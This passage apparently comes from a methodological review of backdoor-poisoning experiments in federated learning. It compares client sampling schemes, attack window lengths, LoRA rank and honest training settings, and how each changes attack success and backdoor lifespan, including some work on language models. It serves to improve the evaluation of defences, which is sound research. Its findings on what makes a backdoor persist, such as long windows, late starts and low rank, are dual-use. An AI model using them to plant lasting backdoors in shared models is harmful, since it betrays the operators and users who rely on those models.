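Chen and colleagues use two probability examples to criticise forced participation. Both support their general point, but the first contains a small error and the second is easy to misread.

In the first example, the server selects 10 of 100 clients, and the attacker wants at least four compromised clients in a round with 99% probability. Chen and colleagues calculate that the attacker would need to compromise 71 clients. That is correct if the draws are independent, so that the server can pick the same client twice, but without replacement the number is 69. The number is so high because the attacker wants near certainty in each round; 40 compromised clients would be enough to average four per round.

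The second example is an attack that lasts for five consecutive rounds. If the server selects 10% of clients each round, Chen and colleagues put the chance of such an attack at $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, and call it almost impossible. That figure is the chance that one particular client is selected in all five rounds. An attacker who controls five of the 100 clients usually needs only one of them to be selected each round, and the chance of that happening in all five rounds is $0.416^5$, or about 1.2%.

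The 1.2% is the probability that an attacker is present in every one of five rounds chosen in advance. In a window of 200 rounds, about 78% of runs would contain a streak of at least five rounds with an attacker present, so short streaks are common under random participation. With five compromised clients, however, a streak as long as Chameleon's 230 rounds is practically impossible, as is an attack that must start in a particular round and continue without a break.

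### Comparisons between random and forced participation

Sun and colleagues made an early comparison of the two schemes. They trained a digit classifier on handwriting from 3,383 people, with 30 selected per round, and the attackers tried to make it read certain writers' sevens as ones. The attackers controlled 3.3% or 0.33% of the clients. To make the comparison fair, the fixed-frequency attacks used the same expected number of attackers per round as the other scheme, with one attacker every round or one every ten rounds.

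The two schemes behaved similarly, but fixed-frequency attacks were slightly more effective. Sun and colleagues used fixed frequency for the rest of their experiments, partly to favour the attacker and partly because it was easier to see which rounds contained an attack.

The attackers enlarged their updates, which probably made the sampling schemes look more alike than they would under ordinary poisoning, where attackers gain from appearing in the same round. One attacker was enough to replace the model, and several in the same round divided one enlarged update among themselves, so extra attackers added nothing. With attackers making up 3.3% of clients, random sampling would also leave more than a third of rounds without any attacker, which may explain the fixed schedule's small advantage.

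In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, Fang and Chen (2023) rejected DBA's guaranteed number of attackers as unrealistic, because a server that can't tell honest clients from malicious ones has to choose at random. They tested DBA and their own attack, F3BA, under both schemes, using plain FedAvg with no defence. F3BA succeeded under both, but DBA failed on the Tiny-ImageNet image dataset when the server selected clients at random.

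That comparison changed the number of malicious updates per round as well as the sampling scheme. Fang and Chen had 4 compromised clients among 20, and Lachnit and Karame list 10 selected per round. Random selection would then pick two attackers per round on average, compared with four in DBA's original set-up. All four would be selected together in only about 4% of rounds, and DBA depends on its attackers acting at the same time. The experiment shows that DBA's success depended on its set-up, but it cannot separate the effect of fewer malicious updates from the effect of attackers rarely acting together.

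Lian and colleagues compare random and forced participation with better controls. Four of their 100 clients were compromised, and the server used ten clients per round. The attack lasted 200 rounds under random participation and 20 under forced participation, where all four attackers joined every round. Both schedules therefore have an expected total of 80 malicious updates. The attackers all used the same complete trigger, and 100 rounds of honest training followed the attack. The table gives the mean ASR and standard deviation over five seeds for four of the six combinations of dataset and model. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

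| Dataset and model | Random, end of window | Forced, end of window | Random, 100 rounds later | Forced, 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, small convolutional network | 92.0% ± 4.7 | 95.8% ± 4.6 | 67.3% ± 11.1 | 30.0% ± 16.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | 94.4% ± 4.9 | 98.5% ± 0.3 | 79.3% ± 13.0 | 43.7% ± 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.0% ± 4.7 | 92.0% ± 0.9 | 53.2% ± 11.5 | 32.0% ± 12.7 |
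| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 81.1% ± 3.5 | 87.6% ± 2.1 | 60.8% ± 3.3 | 35.1% ± 12.8 |

The forced attack looked stronger when the window closed but much weaker 100 rounds later. Whether forcing appears to exaggerate or understate the threat therefore depends on when the evaluator measures the attack. The other two combinations, which used simpler networks, also kept less of the backdoor after the forced schedule, though the difference was smaller.

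The experiment doesn't show why the results differ. The forced schedule is ten times shorter and gives the attackers 40% of every average, so it changes both the length and the intensity of the attack. ASR may be higher at the end of the forced schedule because the last round always contains four attackers. Under random participation, about two attacker-free rounds would, on average, follow the last malicious update before the window ends. The slower attack's backdoor may last longer because it has to survive honest training from the beginning, but nobody has tested this directly.

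The forced schedule also changed the measured difference between attacks. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, four attackers beat a single attacker by 35.5 percentage points at the end of the random schedule, but by only 18.0 points at the end of the forced one. Both attacks did better under the forced schedule, but the four attackers had less room to improve because they were already close to the maximum under the random one.

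### When forced participation is justified

The main argument for forced participation is that it removes a source of noise. Yoo and Kwak compared their methods at a fixed frequency because the results varied less between trials, and switched to random sampling to test them against defences. Less noise lets an experimenter detect a given difference between two attacks with fewer runs, which matters when each run takes thousands of rounds.

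The results of Lian and colleagues support this argument only for the end of the window, where the forced schedule had a smaller standard deviation in all four rows of the table, though the difference for MNIST was negligible. After 100 honest rounds, it had the larger standard deviation in every row. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of spread, and some of the apparent stability at the end of the window arises because an ASR close to 100% has little room to vary. Still, forcing the attackers in may not reduce the number of runs needed to measure lifespan.

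A second argument for fixed frequency is that it can represent compromised fractions too small to simulate directly. Yoo and Kwak tested a fraction of 0.5% with 100 clients, which would be half a client. With ten clients per round, they could represent this fraction by including one attacker every 20 rounds.

A fixed schedule reproduces the average interval between attacker selections but not how much that interval varies. Under random sampling, the interval roughly follows a geometric distribution, and with a mean of 20 rounds it would exceed 40 rounds about 13% of the time. A fixed schedule never goes that long without a malicious update, so it may overstate how well a fast-fading backdoor survives between updates from the attacker.

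Forced participation is also useful for isolating the effect of another setting. Fang and Chen, despite their criticism of DBA's set-up, removed random participation when they studied the components of their own attack. They included all ten clients, one of them malicious, in every round. This design is sensible for testing whether a component helps, but its success rates don't show how well the attack would work in a system that samples phones.

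Experiments can also reduce the noise while still selecting clients at random. Lian and colleagues used the same clients, data and sampling sequence for each attack they compared, so a lucky draw equally helped all attacks that had the same compromised clients. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) drew a fixed number of attack rounds at random from the first 500, using 100 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for a Reddit text task. The attacker did not know when its next round would come. This keeps the gaps between attack rounds irregular but gives every attack the same number of chances. However, the paper chose these numbers so that the baseline attack would have some success, so they are not estimates of how often a real attacker would take part.

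Lian and colleagues recommend reporting actual participation in each round, not only a nominal fraction, under any sampling scheme. For a forced schedule, the evaluation should also report what fraction of clients would have to be compromised to produce the same participation under random sampling. For random participation, it should report a count for each run, because two runs with the same settings can include quite different numbers of malicious updates. The count should include only updates that entered the average, and updates that arrived late or were rejected by a defence should be counted separately.

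The total number of malicious updates alone is not enough, because the same number can arrive close together or far apart. In a 30-round attack window, for example, 17 malicious updates might be spread over 13 rounds, with the last one in round 28. The model would then have two rounds of honest training before the window closed, so the backdoor's lifespan would be two rounds shorter if counted from round 30 than if counted from the last malicious update.

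## Setting how long the attacker is active

When Vuillod and colleagues lengthened the attack window from 30 rounds to 200, the expected number of malicious updates rose from 15 to 100. The longer window changed the ranking of the attacks by lifespan and reversed the apparent effect of a common fine-tuning method on the backdoor.

### Why experiments stop the attack

A backdoor's persistence is hard to judge if the attack never stops. While malicious updates keep arriving, they replace whatever honest training removes, so a high ASR shows only that they replace it fast enough. Lian and colleagues call this "exposure" and use "persistence" only for what remains after the last malicious update. Of the 19 studies of multi-client attacks they reviewed, 12 report no rounds in which only honest clients train.

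A limited window is realistic when something ends the attacker's access, such as a software update that removes the malware from a phone. It is less realistic when nobody has noticed that a hospital's machine is compromised, because that machine would keep contributing until training ends.

### Starting at round 0 or near convergence

Experimenters also have to choose when the window starts. Some have attackers participate from round 0, while others first train a clean model until its accuracy levels off. Lachnit and Karame started their attacks at round 1,000, and Dao and colleagues also waited for the model to converge.

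A late start usually favours the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the same next-word backdoor at different points in a 10,000-round run, using a single-shot attack each time. Backdoors planted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000, as the model was converging, tended to last. The researchers explain that early in training, all clients' updates move the model towards the same common patterns, so the combined update is large and overwrites the backdoor. Later updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each client's data and largely cancel out when averaged.

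*Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024), which introduced the FCBA attack, similarly reports that starting repeated poisoning early reduced both ASR and persistence on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs. In its main experiments, the attack therefore starts at round 314 on CIFAR-10 and round 154 on GTSRB.

How late the attack must start is harder to determine, because a later start can also shorten the attack. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) compared starting points from round 1 to round 450 on CIFAR-10, with poisoning continuing until training ended. Starting at round 100 already gave a high ASR, although the model did not converge until about round 200. The latest starts did worse, possibly because too few rounds remained. This comparison varied the attack's length along with its start. To isolate the effect of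 the start, an experimenter has to keep the attack's length fixed and vary only its starting round.

For a model that trains for years, starting the attack near convergence is a sensible default, since the model is near convergence for most of that time. Starting at round 0 suits a model that the operator trains once and ships. Early attacks can also matter in long-running systems, because people may use a model before it has converged and attackers cannot choose when the server selects them.

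### What happened on EuroSat

Vuillod and colleagues started from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The clients fine-tuned it to sort satellite images from the EuroSat dataset into ten types of land use. The attacker controlled five of the 100 clients and poisoned 25% of their images, or about 1.25% of all the training data. The server applied norm clipping, which shrinks any update that exceeds a set size. Training ran for 1,500 rounds, and the attacker was active from round 0 until the attack window closed.

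In one version of the experiment, clients trained all 85.9 million parameters. In three others they used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps each large matrix of pre-trained weights $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + AB$$

If $W_0$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $A$ is $m \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times n$, where $r$ is the LoRA rank. Vuillod and colleagues used ranks of 32, 8 and 2. At rank 2, the clients trained only 81,400 parameters.

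The fixed patch's ASR did not begin to rise until after the first 15 rounds, although attackers could take part from the beginning. During those rounds, the model was learning the ordinary task. A 30-round window that opens at round 0 is therefore half over before the backdoor starts to form.

Continuing the attack after the ASR is already high can make the backdoor last much longer. With full fine-tuning, windows of 40, 70 and 100 rounds ended at an ASR of 93.5%, 99.1% and 99.8%, but the 60% lifespan was more than three times as long after the 100-round window as after the 40-round one. An evaluator who looked only at the final ASR would probably judge the three attacks equally successful.

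A likely reason is that ASR measures how many triggered images the model assigns to the target class, not how confidently it assigns them. Extra rounds of poisoning can strengthen the association between the trigger and the target class even after the model misclassifies nearly every triggered image, and honest training then takes longer to undo it. Vuillod and colleagues did not measure this directly, but a simple check would be to track the model's average loss on triggered images, which keeps falling as its confidence grows.

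### How the longer window changed the ranking of attacks

The table shows how many rounds each attack needed to reach an ASR of 95%. The last row shows how long the model took to reach 95% clean accuracy under the fixed-patch attack.

| | Full fine-tuning | Rank 32 | Rank 8 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 29 | 30 | 32 | 53 |
| Neurotoxin | 30 | 31 | 34 | 52 |
| DBA | 33 | 35 | 31 | 51 |
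| A3FL | 26 | 18 | 26 | 28 |
| Clean accuracy | 7 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

When the attacker is active for 30 rounds, most of these attacks only approach full strength near the end of that window. With full fine-tuning, A3FL reached full strength four rounds before the end, while DBA did not reach it within the window. A3FL also had the longest lifespan, which is consistent with the paper that introduced it.

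With a 200-round window, every attack had time to build up. The ranking by lifespan was very different, and DBA became particularly effective. Vuillod and colleagues conclude that A3FL had seemed persistent because it was fast. It had more of its backdoor in place when the window ended, so honest training had more to remove.

The ranking changed again at rank 2, where they judged DBA and Neurotoxin to be worse than the fixed patch in both speed and lifespan. Their figures don't support the claim about speed, since both attacks reached 95% one or two rounds before the fixed patch did. Gaps this small are probably noise, because the paper mentions no repeated runs and random selection alone makes the number of malicious updates differ from run to run. A3FL's lead at rank 2 is much less likely to be due to chance, since it needed 28 rounds and the others needed more than 50.

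### How LoRA seemed to weaken the backdoor and then to preserve it

The second reversal concerns the effect of rank on the model. With the 30-round window, a lower rank appeared to protect it. The fixed patch's ASR at the end of the window was 92% at rank 32, 87% at rank 8 and 83% at rank 2. The differences in lifespan were larger, with A3FL's 60% lifespan falling from 400 rounds at rank 32 to 90 at rank 8. An operator reading these results would choose a low rank.

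With the 200-round window, the order was the opposite. The fixed patch had a 60% lifespan of 330 rounds with full fine-tuning, about 760 at rank 32, about 970 at rank 8 and more than 1,500 at rank 2. (The paper leaves it unclear whether these counts begin at round 0 or when the window closes, but the order is the same either way.)

Both results follow if a low rank slows down learning and forgetting alike. A simple model with invented numbers makes this easier to see. Let the strength of the backdoor rise towards 1 during a window of $W$ rounds and decay exponentially afterwards, and let $s$ be the overall speed at which the model changes:

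$$B(W) = 1 - e^{-suW}, \qquad \text{lifespan} = \frac{1}{sv}\,\ln\frac{B(W)}{\gamma}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ set the rates of injection and forgetting, and $\gamma$ is the threshold. Take $u = 0.07$, $v = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, and compare a fast model ($s = 1$) with one that changes at half the speed ($s = 0.5$):

| | Strength after 30 rounds | Lifespan | Strength after 200 rounds | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
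| Fast model | 0.88 | 380 rounds | 1.00 | 511 rounds |
| Slow model | 0.65 | 160 rounds | 1.00 | 1,020 rounds |

The slow model learns too little of the backdoor during a short attack for its slow forgetting to matter. When the attack lasts long enough for both models to learn the backdoor fully, the slow model takes about twice as long as the other to lose it.

The measurements from the real models agree with this account. After round 500, the fully fine-tuned model's parameters varied about 50 times as much between checkpoints 50 rounds apart as the rank-2 model's did. Vuillod and colleagues also plotted the models' internal representations of triggered images. At round 200, these representations were close to the target class in both models. A thousand rounds later, they were still close to it in the rank-2 model but had moved back to the images' true classes in the fully fine-tuned model.

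To test this explanation, Vuillod and colleagues also reset 1% of the LoRA parameters to their starting values every five rounds, which forced the model to relearn part of the ordinary task. The rank-2 model then lost the backdoor within a few hundred rounds, while its accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Dao and colleagues observed the same trade-off with the server's learning rate, which scales the averaged update before the server applies it. A higher rate made the fixed patch quicker to inject and quicker to fade.

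### How far the pattern holds

Vuillod and colleagues repeated the fixed-patch test with the 200-round window on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The table gives 60% lifespans in rounds.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Rank 32 | Rank 8 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSat | 330 | 767 | 960 | Over 1,500 |
| GTSRB | 365 | 699 | 887 | 986 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 200 | 203 | 230 |

The results on GTSRB show the same clear order as those on EuroSat. On CIFAR-10, LoRA more than doubled the lifespan, but the rank made little difference, and 200 and 203 rounds cannot be distinguished without repeated runs. Injection on CIFAR-10 took 28 to 51 rounds, about as long as on EuroSat, so too short a window does not explain the weaker effect. The evidence that LoRA prolongs a fully injected backdoor is therefore stronger than the evidence that each reduction in rank prolongs it further.

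They also varied the attacker's resources on EuroSat. At rank 2, the lifespan was over 1,500 rounds when attackers poisoned 25% of their data, 1,166 at 50%, and over 1,500 again at 100%. There is no obvious reason for the lifespan to be shortest at 50%, so single results at this rank could easily be off by several hundred rounds. Rank 2 still outlasted rank 8 in all three cases.

The same runs suggest that a window's length is better measured in malicious updates than in rounds. The expected numbers of updates below are calculated from the number of rounds needed to reach an ASR of 95%.

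| Compromised clients | Full fine-tuning: rounds | Expected malicious updates | Rank 2: rounds | Expected malicious updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 20 | 186 | 37 |
| 5 | 29 | 15 | 53 | 27 |
| 10 | 18 | 18 | 31 | 31 |

The time needed varies by a factor of five or six, but the number of malicious updates varies much less. With two attackers, a 200-round window was barely long enough at rank 2. The lifespans at ranks 32, 8 and 2 were almost identical, at 577, 587 and 589 rounds. The explanation above predicts similar lifespans for a window of intermediate length, where the slower model's incomplete injection offsets its slower forgetting.

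Language models may need different windows from image models. On EuroSat, learning the fixed patch took about four times as many rounds as learning the ordinary task. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) builds on earlier findings that models often learn a backdoor faster than their main task. It describes a malicious signal that rises early and shrinks once the model has learned the association. If so, a 30-round window could be long enough for a language model but too short for an image model.

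Low rank also seems to hinder injection in language models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) trained a single model centrally with 25 poisoned examples, and the attack succeeded 52% of the time on average at rank 8 but 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) found injection harder at rank 512 than at rank 1,024 in federated language models, although the attacker there was the server. These experiments concern the speed of injection. Vuillod and colleagues leave open whether a low rank also makes a language model slower to forget a backdoor.

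### Whether to extend the window

Vuillod and colleagues regard short attack windows as one of the main shortcomings of current work. They advise experimenters to use longer windows, because measuring a backdoor's lifespan under worst-case conditions requires them.

This is good advice for measuring how quickly a model forgets a backdoor it has fully learned. But an attacker who has only 30 rounds is better off with A3FL, because its backdoor does last longer in that case. Testing with a short window measured this correctly, and the mistake was to conclude that A3FL's backdoor is harder to forget. Likewise, a low rank is of some help to an operator who can detect and remove attackers within 30 rounds, but it may make the problem worse for one who can't.

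It is also hard to tell when an attack window is long enough, because a high ASR does not prove that injection is complete. Vuillod and colleagues saw signs that even 200 rounds were too few for DBA to finish injecting its backdoor, although its ASR had passed 95% by round 51 at the latest.

Their experiments do not separate the effect of a longer window from the effect of a later end. All their windows opened at round 0, so the longer ones also closed later, when the model was closer to convergence. By the reasoning of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a backdoor left in such a model should last longer whatever the window's length. Clean accuracy had passed 95% well before round 30, so the effect of closing later may be small here, but it could be large for a model trained from scratch. Closing every window at the same round and opening the longer ones earlier would avoid the problem.

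No single window answers every question, so the design should follow from what the evaluator wants to know:

| Question | Design | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| What can an attacker with limited time achieve? | The same window for every attack, as long as the attacker's access is likely to last | ASR when the window closes, and lifespan |
| How fast does each attack work? | A window long enough for all of them | Rounds and malicious updates needed to reach a set ASR |
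| Which backdoor does the model forget more slowly? | Stop each attack when it reaches the same ASR | Lifespan |

An evaluator who does not know how long an attacker would have should test several windows, such as 10, 30, 100 and 300 rounds, and plot lifespan against window length for each attack. If two curves cross, as those of A3FL and DBA presumably would, the crossing point is more informative than either ranking. Each attack needs to run only once, because the evaluator can save the global model at the end of each window and continue from each copy with honest clients only. This saves little computing, since the follow-up periods take most of the time, but it gives all the windows the same history of selected clients. It also brings back the problem of different closing rounds, so at least one comparison should hold the closing round fixed.

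Matching attacks on ASR before the follow-up period removes a fast attack's head start. Lian and colleagues did this unintentionally on CIFAR-10. Four attackers who all used a complete trigger and four who each used one piece of it reached nearly the same ASR by the end of a 200-round window. After 100 more rounds without attacks, the ASR of the divided trigger was 9.6 percentage points lower than that of the complete trigger on one model and 16.5 points lower on another. Because the two started almost level, the difference must come from how fast each backdoor faded.

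Attacks should be matched at an ASR low enough for differences between them to remain measurable. Two attacks that both stop at 99.8% could still differ greatly in how firmly the model has learned them. When Lian and colleagues calibrated that experiment, the complete trigger never reached 90% on CIFAR-10, which leaves some room below the maximum. Because ASR also fluctuates from round to round, the stopping rule should use an average over several rounds. The evaluator should report how many malicious updates each attack needed to reach the chosen level. An attack that never reaches it should be excluded from the comparison of lifespans, but its failure should be reported as a result.

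A longer attack window generally requires a longer follow-up period. In Dao and colleagues' experiment with FedAvg on CIFAR-10, A3FL and IBA were both still above the 50% threshold when the follow-up ended. Both therefore received the maximum lifespan of 299 rounds, so the experiment cannot show which would have lasted longer.

### Attackers who pause or come back

All these designs assume that the attacker poisons every update it can during one continuous window. Real attackers might skip rounds to avoid attention. *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model that detects anomalies in surveillance video. Four organisations trained the model together, and all took part in every round. One was compromised and taught the model to treat anomalies in badly lit scenes as normal.

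Under FedAvg, the continuous attack's success rate peaked at 77.1% and the sparse attack's at 56.7%. But once poisoning stopped, the sparse attack's success rate took 120 rounds to settle below 25%, compared with 82 for the continuous attack. Kaur and colleagues infer that gradual injection produces a backdoor that better resists dilution.

Their detailed results barely support that inference. They ran each attack with five settings for the share of parameters it could change, and the difference comes almost entirely from one setting, where the sparse attack took 250 rounds and the continuous one 53. Across the other four settings, the sparse attack averaged 88 rounds and the continuous one 89. Under FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that keeps clients' models closer to the global one, the continuous attack took longer, at 136 rounds against 119. A threshold of 25% is also low for a model that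 might miss some anomalies in dark scenes without any attack. The experiment does show that a sparse attack reduces clean accuracy less, by an average of 1.7 points under FedAvg compared with 7.5 for the continuous attack.

An attacker might also leave and return. *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes cryptographic identity checks to stop malicious clients from rejoining after the server has expelled them. Without such checks, an attacker could be active in several separate periods. Vuillod and colleagues leave this case to future work, asking how well a second attack would work if part of the first backdoor remained. No published experiment appears to have resolved this question for a federated backdoor.

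The answer depends on whether partial progress survives the gap. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, analyse a simpler system in which one trainer at a time updates the model and each step goes to a malicious trainer with probability $p$. The attacker needs $\tau$ malicious steps to plant the backdoor. If honest steps in between do no harm to its progress, the expected wait is $\tau/p$. If any honest step wipes out the progress, the attacker needs $\tau$ malicious steps in a row, and the expected wait is

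$$\sum_{i=1}^{\tau} \frac{1}{p^i}$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $\tau = 3$, this gives 30 steps in the favourable case and 1,110 in the other. Seddik and colleagues assume that once the backdoor is in place, a single malicious step fully restores it, so forgetting starts over. FedAvg mixes honest and malicious updates in the same round, so its behaviour probably lies between these extremes.

Work on removing backdoors from centrally trained models suggests that a model with a low ASR can still relearn its backdoor quickly. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a few epochs of training on a small number of poisoned samples brought the ASR of apparently cleaned models back above 80% in most cases, while models that had never had a backdoor resisted the same treatment.

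The head start seems to depend on how the backdoor disappeared. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), a defence that directly edits LoRA weights reduced the ASR to 0%, but one epoch of training on five poisoned examples returned it to 100%. Models that had instead been trained further on clean data recovered the backdoor more slowly, and recovery slowed as the amount of clean data increased. Honest rounds after an attack are closer to this kind of retraining, so a returning attacker should have less of an advantage after a long gap between windows than after a short one.

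To test this, an experimenter would run the second attack window on two models, one that had forgotten an earlier backdoor and a control that had never been attacked, with the same clients selected in the same rounds. The head start is the difference in the number of malicious updates needed to reach a given ASR. Repeating the test with gaps of different lengths between the windows would show how fast the head start shrinks.

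The number of attackers may also change during a window. Vuillod and colleagues suggest a case in which an attacker starts with one device, builds up to five and then loses them one by one. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) let each malicious client decide every round whether to poison or behave honestly, so the number of malicious updates varies widely. However, they were testing a defence against untargeted poisoning and so did not report backdoor lifespans. A fair test for backdoors would compare a rising and falling number of attackers with a constant number that sends the same total of malicious updates. It should count lifespan from the last malicious update, since an attack that tapers off may end well before the window closes.

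## Setting the honest clients' training and the server

How fast a backdoor fades after the last malicious update depends on the honest clients' training settings, which the experimenter chooses. Lachnit and Karame argue that researchers have mostly chosen these settings ad hoc while tuning the attacker's training more carefully, and that this makes attacks look stronger than they are.

### How the settings change the balance

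The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each training step. The number of local epochs $E$ is how many times a client goes through its data in a round, and the batch size $B$ is how many examples it uses per step. Momentum $\mu$ carries part of each step into the next one, and weight decay $\lambda$ shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If $g_s$ is the gradient at step $s$ (the direction in which the error rises fastest), the client computes

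$$v_s = g_s + \lambda\theta_s + \mu v_{s-1}, \qquad \theta_{s+1} = \theta_s - \eta v_s$$

A client that trains on $n$ examples for $E$ epochs in batches of $B$ takes $E\lfloor n/B \rfloor$ steps per round. With 500 images, two epochs in batches of 64 give 14 steps, while ten epochs in batches of 32 give 150. Honest clients that take more or larger steps usually send larger updates, which can overwrite more of the backdoor. Momentum can enlarge steps, as a higher learning rate does. When successive gradients point in the same direction, a momentum of 0.9 makes steps up to 10 times as large, and 0.99 up to 100 times.

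Smaller batches make training noisier, which tends to favour general patterns over memorised ones. Weight decay discourages the large parameter values that a backdoor may depend on.

The attackers' updates depend on the same settings. Lachnit and Karame put both learning rates into their two-group equation, where $\alpha$ is the attackers' share and $\beta$ is their learning rate divided by the honest one:

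$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - (1-\alpha)\,\eta\,\nabla F_{\text{honest}}(\theta_t) - \alpha\,\beta\,\eta\,\nabla F_{\text{malicious}}(\theta_t)$$

If the two gradients were equally large and pointed in opposite directions, the attackers would prevail when $\alpha\beta > 1-\alpha$. The honest learning rate cancels out of this condition, so raising it shifts the balance only if the attackers leave their own rate unchanged. Any further benefit has to come from how larger steps change what the network learns. Lachnit and Karame also expect larger steps to discourage memorisation.

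The equation treats all honest clients as one, so it can't represent disagreement between clients with different data. It also keeps $\alpha$ fixed, although the attackers' share varies by round when clients participate at random. This version assumes a single step on all the data, but Lachnit and Karame later add repeated steps, momentum and weight decay.

To get numbers from the equation, they trained a tiny network to tell which of two coordinates is larger, with a backdoor that mislabels one region of the plane. The ordinary task also covers that region, so honest training directly contradicts the backdoor. In a real trigger attack, honest clients have no triggered images. The toy model therefore probably exaggerates how strongly honest clients resist the backdoor, and the experiments on real attacks are much better evidence.

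### What published attacks use

The survey by Lachnit and Karame also covers training settings, which they took from the published code wherever it differed from the paper. Of the 14 papers with known values, 12 give honest clients two local epochs and 13 give them a momentum of 0.9. Learning rates vary much more, as these eight examples show:

| Attack | Honest learning rate | Attackers' learning rate | Honest epochs | Attackers' epochs |
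|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 15 |
| DBA | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 6 |
| 3DFed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 15 |
| DarkFed | 0.1 | 0.005 | 2 | 2 |
| CerP | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2 | 1 |
| F3BA | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2 | 2 |
| A3FL | 0.002 during the attack | 0.002 | 2 | 2 |
| Neurotoxin | Rises to 0.2, then falls to 0.0001 | 0.02 | 2 | 10 |

In seven of the 14 papers, the attackers train for more epochs than the honest clients. In Neurotoxin, the honest clients' learning rate reaches its minimum around round 2,000, and an attacker active after that would use a rate 200 times as high.

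The honest clients' learning-rate schedule can greatly affect an attack's measured results. In A3FL's published code, the honest learning rate drops suddenly to 0.002 when the attack begins. Lachnit and Karame replaced this schedule with a constant rate of 0.02 and changed nothing else. The average ASR after the attack fell by about 42% and the 50% lifespan by up to 79%, while clean accuracy fell by up to 9.7%.

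However, the attackers' learning rate stayed at 0.002, so the change also made it a tenth of the honest clients' rate. An attacker who noticed this would raise their own rate. The example shows that the original result depended on the schedule, but not how well A3FL would do against a constant rate after the attacker made that adjustment.

### The main experiments

To allow for such adjustments, Lachnit and Karame varied honest and malicious settings together and looked at the highest ASR the attackers could reach for each honest setting. They tested A3FL, Chameleon, DarkFed and FCBA on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet20, a small image network. Each round, the server drew 10 of 100 clients at random, and 10% of all clients were compromised. The attack started at round 1,000 and lasted 200 rounds, followed by 4,000 rounds of honest training.

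The table gives the fall in the highest ASR, averaged over the attack window, in percentage points:

| Change in honest training | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Local epochs from 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
| Batch size from 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | Some runs collapsed |
| Momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 26.8 |
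| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 9.9 |

Changing the honest clients' training settings barely weakened A3FL while the attack was active, but it made the backdoor fade much faster afterwards. Raising the learning rate cut its longest lifespan by 87%, and raising weight decay cut it by 96%. Smaller batches lowered its highest average ASR after the attack by 44.7 points. An evaluator who measured A3FL only while the attack was active would conclude that these settings hardly affect it.

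Some of these changes reduce clean accuracy much more than others. A learning rate of 0.2 made the model more robust than 0.05 did, with about the same clean accuracy. For every attack except FCBA, changing the epochs altered clean accuracy by less than three points, and changing the batch size by less than one. The highest momentum lowered it by up to 24.8 points. FCBA enlarges its updates, so some combinations of settings made the whole model collapse.

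The learning rate affected FCBA in the same direction on two larger networks and on Tiny-ImageNet, where clean accuracy fell by up to 20.8 points at the highest rate. IBA was a partial exception for the other settings, since its ASR after the attack was lowest at five epochs and a batch size of 64 and rose again with more epochs or smaller batches.

The lifespans also depend on the honest clients' learning rate, which keeps decaying after the attack. It shrinks by 0.1% every round, so it falls by a factor of about 55 over the 4,000 follow-up rounds. Honest training is therefore much weaker by the time a backdoor has survived the early rounds, and the last thousand rounds of a long lifespan are much weaker evidence of durability than the first thousand. An evaluation should plot the honest learning rate alongside the ASR so that readers can see this effect.

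A regression on all the runs compared the honest clients' five training settings on a common scale. Learning rate and number of epochs had statistically significant effects on ASR during the attack. For ASR after the attack and for lifespan, batch size and weight decay were also significant. Momentum was not significant for any of the three measures, although raising it had shortened the longest lifespans by 47% to 85%.

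The R-squared values, which give the share of variation the regression explains, were only 0.16 to 0.19. Lachnit and Karame call this a moderate fit. Low values are unsurprising because the regression pools four very different attacks and leaves out both the type of attack and the attackers' own settings. Honest settings may still be important, but with so much variation unexplained, the coefficients can't reliably predict the ASR in another experiment.

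### Attackers who retune in response

Lachnit and Karame then searched for training settings for honest clients that balance clean accuracy against ASR. They recommend a learning rate of 0.15 that shrinks by 0.1% per round, ten local epochs, a batch size of 32, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. The last two values are already common in attack papers.

The server has to send these settings to every client, so an attacker can see them and respond. One simulated attacker picked the best value of each of its own settings separately, and another searched over all of them together. Each came in two versions, one that ignored damage to clean accuracy and one that limited it to five points. The results for A3FL without any defence, some of them calculated from the reductions and averages in the paper, come from a shorter test with a 100-round window and a 1,000-round follow-up:

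| Honest settings and attacker | Mean ASR during attack | Mean ASR afterwards | 50% lifespan | Clean accuracy during attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings for both | 95.6% | 74.5% | 1,000 rounds | 86.9% |
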